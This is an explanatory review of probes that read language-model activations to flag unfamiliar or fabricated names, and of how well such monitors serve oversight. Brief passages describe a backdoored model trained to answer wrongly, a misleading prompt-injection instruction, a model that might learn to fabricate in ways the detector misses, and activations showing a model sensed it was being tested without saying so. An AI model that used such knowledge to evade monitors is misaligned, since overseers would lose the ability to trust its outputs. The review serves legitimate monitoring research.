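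Du and colleagues tested 122 types of fact, each with 50 real entities and 50 invented ones. In the Pythia model they examined most closely, entities that appeared more often in the training text tended to have lower scores. Their models were older and had not been trained as assistants. The newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested mostly followed a single sentence in the prompt, however popular its subject was, so if a simple prompt says that someone is a plumber, a model today would probably accept it.

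A name can also suggest facts without identifying anyone. Given "Antonio Moreno communicates in English. Antonio Moreno communicates in", Phi-1.5 answered "Spanish" until Tighidet and colleagues removed the effect of the entropy neurons. The answer may have come from stored information about a particular Antonio Moreno or from the name's association with Spanish. An invented person's name could produce the same answer if it combined familiar parts.

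These studies change a fact about one individual, whereas the plumber and the basketball player are two people, and the facts about both can be true. The model therefore has to keep two entities that share a name apart, rather than choose between sources. Llama 2 7B does this for the two Georgias, but it had learned about both in training. The slightly lower scores on MemoReason's mixed documents hint that the task may be harder when the model learns about one of the entities only from the prompt.

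Word order should matter here. In "Michael Jordan is a plumber", the name comes before the new fact, so the activations at the name should match those for the basketball player. In "The plumber is called Michael Jordan", they can already reflect the plumber. A researcher could ask the model about facts that neither sentence states and count how often the answers fit the basketball player. If the second sentence produced fewer such answers, early recognition of the name would be at least partly responsible for the errors.

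## Whether an unfamiliarity signal can be used for oversight

A company that deploys a language model could run a familiarity probe on every question and intervene when a name looks new. The system might then decline to answer, search for information or alert a person. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. An unfamiliarity signal would mainly help with mistakes, because a model can take unauthorised actions even when the prompt contains no new names.

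The case for using the signal has five premises:

1. The model's activations encode how unfamiliar a name is.
2. A probe can read this for names and prompts outside its training data.
3. The reading corresponds to something the overseer needs to know.
4. The reading stays valid when developers retrain the model or people use it differently.
5. Acting on the reading gives better results than ignoring it.

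Experiments on several families of open models support the claim that activations encode unfamiliarity. The other steps in the argument are less certain, and the monitor is useful only if every step holds.

### A check before the model answers

Brzezinka's second study tested a familiarity probe as a *gate*, a check, made before the model writes anything, on whether it should answer from memory. For each of four models, the study used 240 real and 80 invented Polish names, none of them from the probe's training data. The probe needed only one pass through the question.

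The competing detectors needed at least one finished answer. Semantic entropy needed five answers and another language model to group them by meaning. MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore use the model's activations as it writes to detect signs of fabrication. The table gives AUROCs for the probe, semantic entropy and MIND. It omits EigenTrack and D²HScore, which did worse than MIND on average.

| Task | Method | Bielik 11B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
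|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or real name | Familiarity probe | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.903 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.585 |
| | MIND | 0.653 | 0.677 | 0.717 | 0.601 |
| Wrong or right answer about a real name | Familiarity probe | 0.764 | 0.409 | 0.914 | 0.722 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.782 |
| | MIND | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.858 |

In every model, the probe separated invented from real names better than any detector that used the answer, beating the best of them by 0.14 to 0.30. It also beat a classifier that used only spelling, which scored 0.79. The comparison doesn't settle how good the published detectors are, because Brzezinka had to adapt them. MIND, for example, normally learns from automatically collected Wikipedia text, but Brzezinka trained it on labelled names.

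The probe therefore works on new names, but these results provide little evidence about whether it works on new kinds of prompt. Brzezinka used one short question for people and one for places, and always requested a one-sentence answer. A monitor would also have to handle emails, contracts and long conversations. Even changing the language of the question weakened the probes in the Gemma models when the names were also new.

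### From a new name to a wrong answer

An overseer usually wants to know whether an answer is wrong rather than whether a name is new. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers most consistently, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 in all four models, while the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.91.

Qwen3's score of 0.914, the highest, depends on very few cases, because the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real names. Gemma's score of 0.409, the lowest, may reflect how the answers were graded rather than more wrong answers about familiar names. The judge usually counted declining as correct, and Gemma declined mostly when names were unfamiliar. The difference between the two best methods was not statistically significant in any of the four models.

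The probe's score also can't be read as a probability of error, because the probe had learned to estimate whether a name was real. When Brzezinka treated it as one, it was off by 0.41 to 0.64 on average. Rescaling the score reduced the gap to 0.063 or less, but the models were wrong so often that giving every question the same estimate would have done just as well.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 names are fabricated, and the detector catches 90% of the fabricated names but wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. It would flag 45 fabricated names and 95 genuine ones.

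| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or 32%. In general,

share of flags that are right = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

where r is the share of names that are fabricated, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate on genuine names. In the example, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32.

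AUROC does not depend on r, so it does not reveal this problem. In Brzezinka's test, where a quarter of the names were invented, a detector with the same 90% and 10% rates would flag 72 invented names and 24 real ones, so 75% of its flags would be right. For 75% of its flags to be right on the company's 1,000 names, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% while it still caught 90% of the fabricated names.

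### Private projects and recent products

The example assumes that the detector rarely flags genuine names. But many genuine names in a company's documents may be new to the model, such as a project's code name or the name of a small supplier or a product released last month. The signal mostly reflects how often a name appeared in training, so the detector is likely to flag many of these too.

Suppose 100 of the 950 genuine names are new to the model, and the detector flags 90% of them, just as it does with fabricated names. It still flags 10% of the other 850. There are then 90 + 85 = 175 false alarms, and only 45 of the 220 flags (about 20%) are correct. The detector may flag fewer than 90% of the new genuine names, since Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name latents missed many recent song titles. But a lower rate would still leave many false alarms, concentrated on the names that matter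 most to the company.

If genuine new names and fabricated names get similar unfamiliarity scores, any threshold that avoids flagging the genuine ones also misses the fabricated ones. Telling them apart requires information from outside the model, such as a list of the company's projects or a search of its files.

The prompt may also contain the answer. If a user pastes in a project plan and asks who leads the project, a gate that declines questions with unfamiliar names would block one that the model could easily answer. A signal for whether the prompt contains the answer would be more useful here than a signal for familiarity, and a probe for the source of an answer could check whether the model took the leader's name from the plan.

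### Names the model writes itself

An overseer can also check the names in the model's answer, such as those of court cases or journal articles. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, developed a detector that scores these names token by token as the model writes. It was not designed for names in the user's question. If a user asked about Serena Williams, whom the model knows well, the detector could still flag an invented coach in the reply.

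To train the detector, Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with every fabricated name marked. They collected thousands of prompts about specialist topics, famous people, citations and legal cases, and asked the models for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each person, place, date or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted anything with either of the last two labels as fabricated.

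The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A human annotator, working independently with web search, agreed with 84% of a sample of only 50 labels. They also inserted 904 errors into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 729 of the errors (80.6%), but it also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as fabricated. The detector's results therefore measure agreement with imperfect labels, and it may be right in some cases counted as mistakes.

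The simplest version is a linear probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers:

p(i) = σ(w · h(i) + b)

Here h(i) is the activation vector at token i, w and b are the probe's learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens. If the four tokens of "Tovashky" scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the name would score 0.8.

Using the highest score makes sense because an error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. The researchers first trained the probe on the score of every token, which makes learning easier. They then gradually switched to training it on the highest score in each labelled span, so that it could learn to pick out the token with the error.

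A second version adds *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra trainable weights in the model's layers. The table compares both versions with semantic entropy in Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of fabricated names or wrong answers that the version with adapters caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | With adapters, AUROC | With adapters, share caught |
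|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The linear probe's advantage was clearest in long answers, which can mix true and fabricated names. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did slightly worse than semantic entropy on mathematics (0.845 compared with 0.852) and slightly worse than a simple measure of next-token uncertainty on trivia (0.918 compared with 0.938).

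The detector distinguished right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems, even though the problems contain no fabricated names and its training included no mathematics. This suggests that it does not respond to unfamiliarity alone. It may have learned a more general sign that the model is likely to be wrong, which would make it more useful to an overseer but less informative about how models represent new names.

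A more flexible probe added little. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of labels but replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. For long factual answers in Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate from 69% to only 70%. They report a larger gain in AUROC, from 0.902 to 0.953, but their table lists the same numbers for accuracy, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong.

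Obeso and colleagues say their detector's main conceptual gap is that it does not cover errors about relationships. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed a real paper to Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it, so the answer was wrong but contained no fabricated name. The detector also does not target contradictions between an answer and a document in the prompt.

These limits matter for names that users supply. If a prompt described Tovashky and the model repeated her name correctly, a web search would find no support for it, so the labelling rule would count it as fabricated. The detector might learn the same mistake, though the researchers did not test such names.

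### Reading facts instead of familiarity

When a prompt describes Tovashky, an overseer may care more about whether the model reports her details correctly than about whether her name is new. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read such details from the model's activations in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. A *propositional probe* produces a list of statements, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which an overseer can compare with the model's answer.

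They used Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts about two people. Each person had a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so each text contained six facts. The method has three steps:

1. At every token, separate probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction per possible word. It chooses the direction that best matches the activations, or none if every match is too weak.
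2. For each country, occupation or food, the method calculates how strongly that token is bound to each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the highest binding score.

The binding score for tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = z(s)ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z(t)

where z(s) and z(t) are the activations at the two tokens. U picks out 50 directions that carry binding information, from a total of 5,120 dimensions, and S gives more weight to the important ones. Tokens with matching binding IDs should get a high score. Feng and colleagues found the 50 directions from a matrix of second derivatives, known as a Hessian, and confirmed that swapping two names' activations along them made the model swap the names' attributes.

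The researchers fitted the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on the same facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They compared the probes with asking the model directly, for example, what John's occupation is. In the table, "All right" is the share of texts for which a method gave exactly the six correct facts. "Overlap" is the number of facts that appear in both the method's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either.

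| Text | Questions, all right | Probe, all right | Questions, overlap | Probe, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, misleading instruction | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, misleading instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
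| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

For example, suppose the probe finds every word but swaps the two people's countries. Four of its six facts are right, and its list and the correct list together contain eight different facts, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. A probe that found every word but guessed the pairings would typically get three facts right, with nine different facts across the two lists, for an overlap of 0.33. The researchers measured this same overlap on simple sentences when they replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, so the binding score contributes much of the accuracy.

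In ordinary conditions, asking the model works at least as well as using the probe. The probe is more useful when the model's output is wrong. One test imitated a *prompt injection*, in which untrusted text in the prompt changes what a model does, by placing the misleading instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. The model's answers became much worse, but the probe's readings hardly changed. This was perhaps an easy case, because a model still needs the correct fact in order to give its opposite.

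The last row is a more demanding test. Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, as an attacker might to create a hidden fault called a *backdoor*. The model then never answered correctly, but most of the facts could still be read from its activations.

A third case involved gender stereotypes. The texts stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female occupations, and the model often answered incorrectly when a text went against the stereotype. The binding score was much less biased than the model's answers, but still somewhat biased. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect how the model binds the facts as well as how it answers, so a probe that reads the binding has some of the same error.

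For a novel name, the main obstacle is the probes' fixed vocabulary of between 14 and 60 words of each kind. The name probe has no direction for "Tovashky", so it would not detect her name. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that earlier probes for whole statements could not detect unanticipated ones, and describes the method of Feng and colleagues as a partial solution. That method can combine known words in new ways but cannot add new words.

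The binding score itself needs no word list, and Feng and colleagues used it without one in the gender test. A monitor could therefore compare the activations at "Lyon" with those at "ky" and at "Alice", if another method had already located the two names. Feng and colleagues did not test this. They also found that the score did not clearly separate the second and third people in a text, so it may be too imprecise for texts that describe more than two people.

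### When the model or its use changes

Developers update their models often, and an update can make a probe's readings less reliable. In the backdoor test, extra training lowered the propositional probes' overlap on Spanish stories from 0.78 to 0.68, and the share of texts for which they got all six facts right from 26% to 9%. The readings were still informative, but a monitor that needed all six facts would have failed on most texts.

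A familiarity reading should change when a model learns about new people. Gottesman and Geva's probe did respond to such training, but its readings barely reflected the model's loss of accuracy on some other entities. Brzezinka's results don't show whether a probe trained before a model update would still work afterward, because each model had its own probe.

One solution might be to keep the detector in a second model that doesn't change. Obeso and colleagues tested detectors in five models on text written by the other models. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the detector's own model. A detector can therefore be in a different model from the one that generated the names, although running a second model takes more compute than reading activations that already exist.

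Detectors in larger models did better, and every detector did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned too few facts to recognise a larger model's correct statements. If so, a company that upgrades its main model but keeps an old detector is likely to get more false alarms, because the new model will mention real things that are unfamiliar to the detector.

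A probe's performance also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Short answers are much easier to label, so a developer may be tempted to train on them alone.

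Adding a detector can also change the model's answers if the detector uses adapters, which alter the computation that produces them. A linear probe only reads the activations. Obeso and colleagues limited the effect of adapters by penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities. With a medium penalty, Llama 3.1 8B had a detection AUROC of 0.890, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 52.8% of the time, so the quality of its writing did not noticeably suffer.

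None of these studies trained a model to lower its own unfamiliarity score, which would be a harder test. A developer might do this unintentionally by rewarding answers that the detector doesn't flag. The model could then learn to fabricate less, or to fabricate with activations that the detector doesn't recognise. The score would improve either way, so the developer would need to check the answers independently to find out which had happened.

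### What to do with a flag

A flag is useful only if the response to it improves the result. To measure this for his gate, Brzezinka ranked the questions from lowest to highest risk and calculated the error rate for the safest question, the two safest, and so on up to the full set. The average of these error rates is lower when the ranking puts the questions the model answers correctly ahead of those it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers two of four questions correctly. The average is 0.21 if the ranking puts those two first (error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2) and 0.79 if it puts them last.

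| Gate | Bielik 11B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (error rate on all questions) | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 |

Across all four models, semantic entropy averages 0.708 and the probe averages 0.797. Nearly all of the difference comes from Gemma, where the judge counted declining to answer as correct. Gemma was wrong on 90% of the questions it did answer, and no method ranked those questions well. Without Gemma, the two methods are nearly tied, with averages of 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.825 for the probe, and the probe doesn't need finished answers.

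The improvement over having no gate is modest, especially for Qwen3, because a gate cannot supply facts that a model lacks. The system has to get them elsewhere, and a gate that runs before the model answers leaves time to do so. Brzezinka suggests sending questions about unfamiliar names to a search system. The study measured only how well the gate ranked the questions, so it does not show whether searching would help.

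Obeso and colleagues tested a different response, in which the model stopped answering and declined the question as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold. Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and answered fewer than 30% of those it attempted correctly. Lowering the threshold made its remaining answers more accurate, and this held for every model they tested.

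However, meaningfully reducing fabrication meant losing about half of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the unmonitored model would answer fewer than 240 correctly, and the monitored one fewer than about 120. Obeso and colleagues consider this tradeoff impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

The best response therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In the example with 1,000 names, the system would have to check 140 flagged names to find 45 fabricated ones, or about three checks for each. If a check is an automatic search that takes a second, the detector could be worth using. If the system declines to answer instead, the detector could be harmful, because 95 questions about genuine names would go unanswered, many of them perhaps about the company's own projects.

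### How far developers trust such monitors

Anthropic is working on monitors that read activations, though for a wider range of problems than unfamiliar names. Its interpretability team considers this work more urgent than before because overseers have mostly relied on a model's answers and written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AISI also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

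A newer approach translates activations into ordinary text, which avoids the fixed vocabulary of propositional probes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. In principle, the description could mention a name that no researcher had anticipated.

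In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. But the method's training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm their findings.

Lindsey writes that monitors that read activations need to be improved and evaluated as well as deployed. This suggests that Anthropic does not yet regard them as a proven safeguard.
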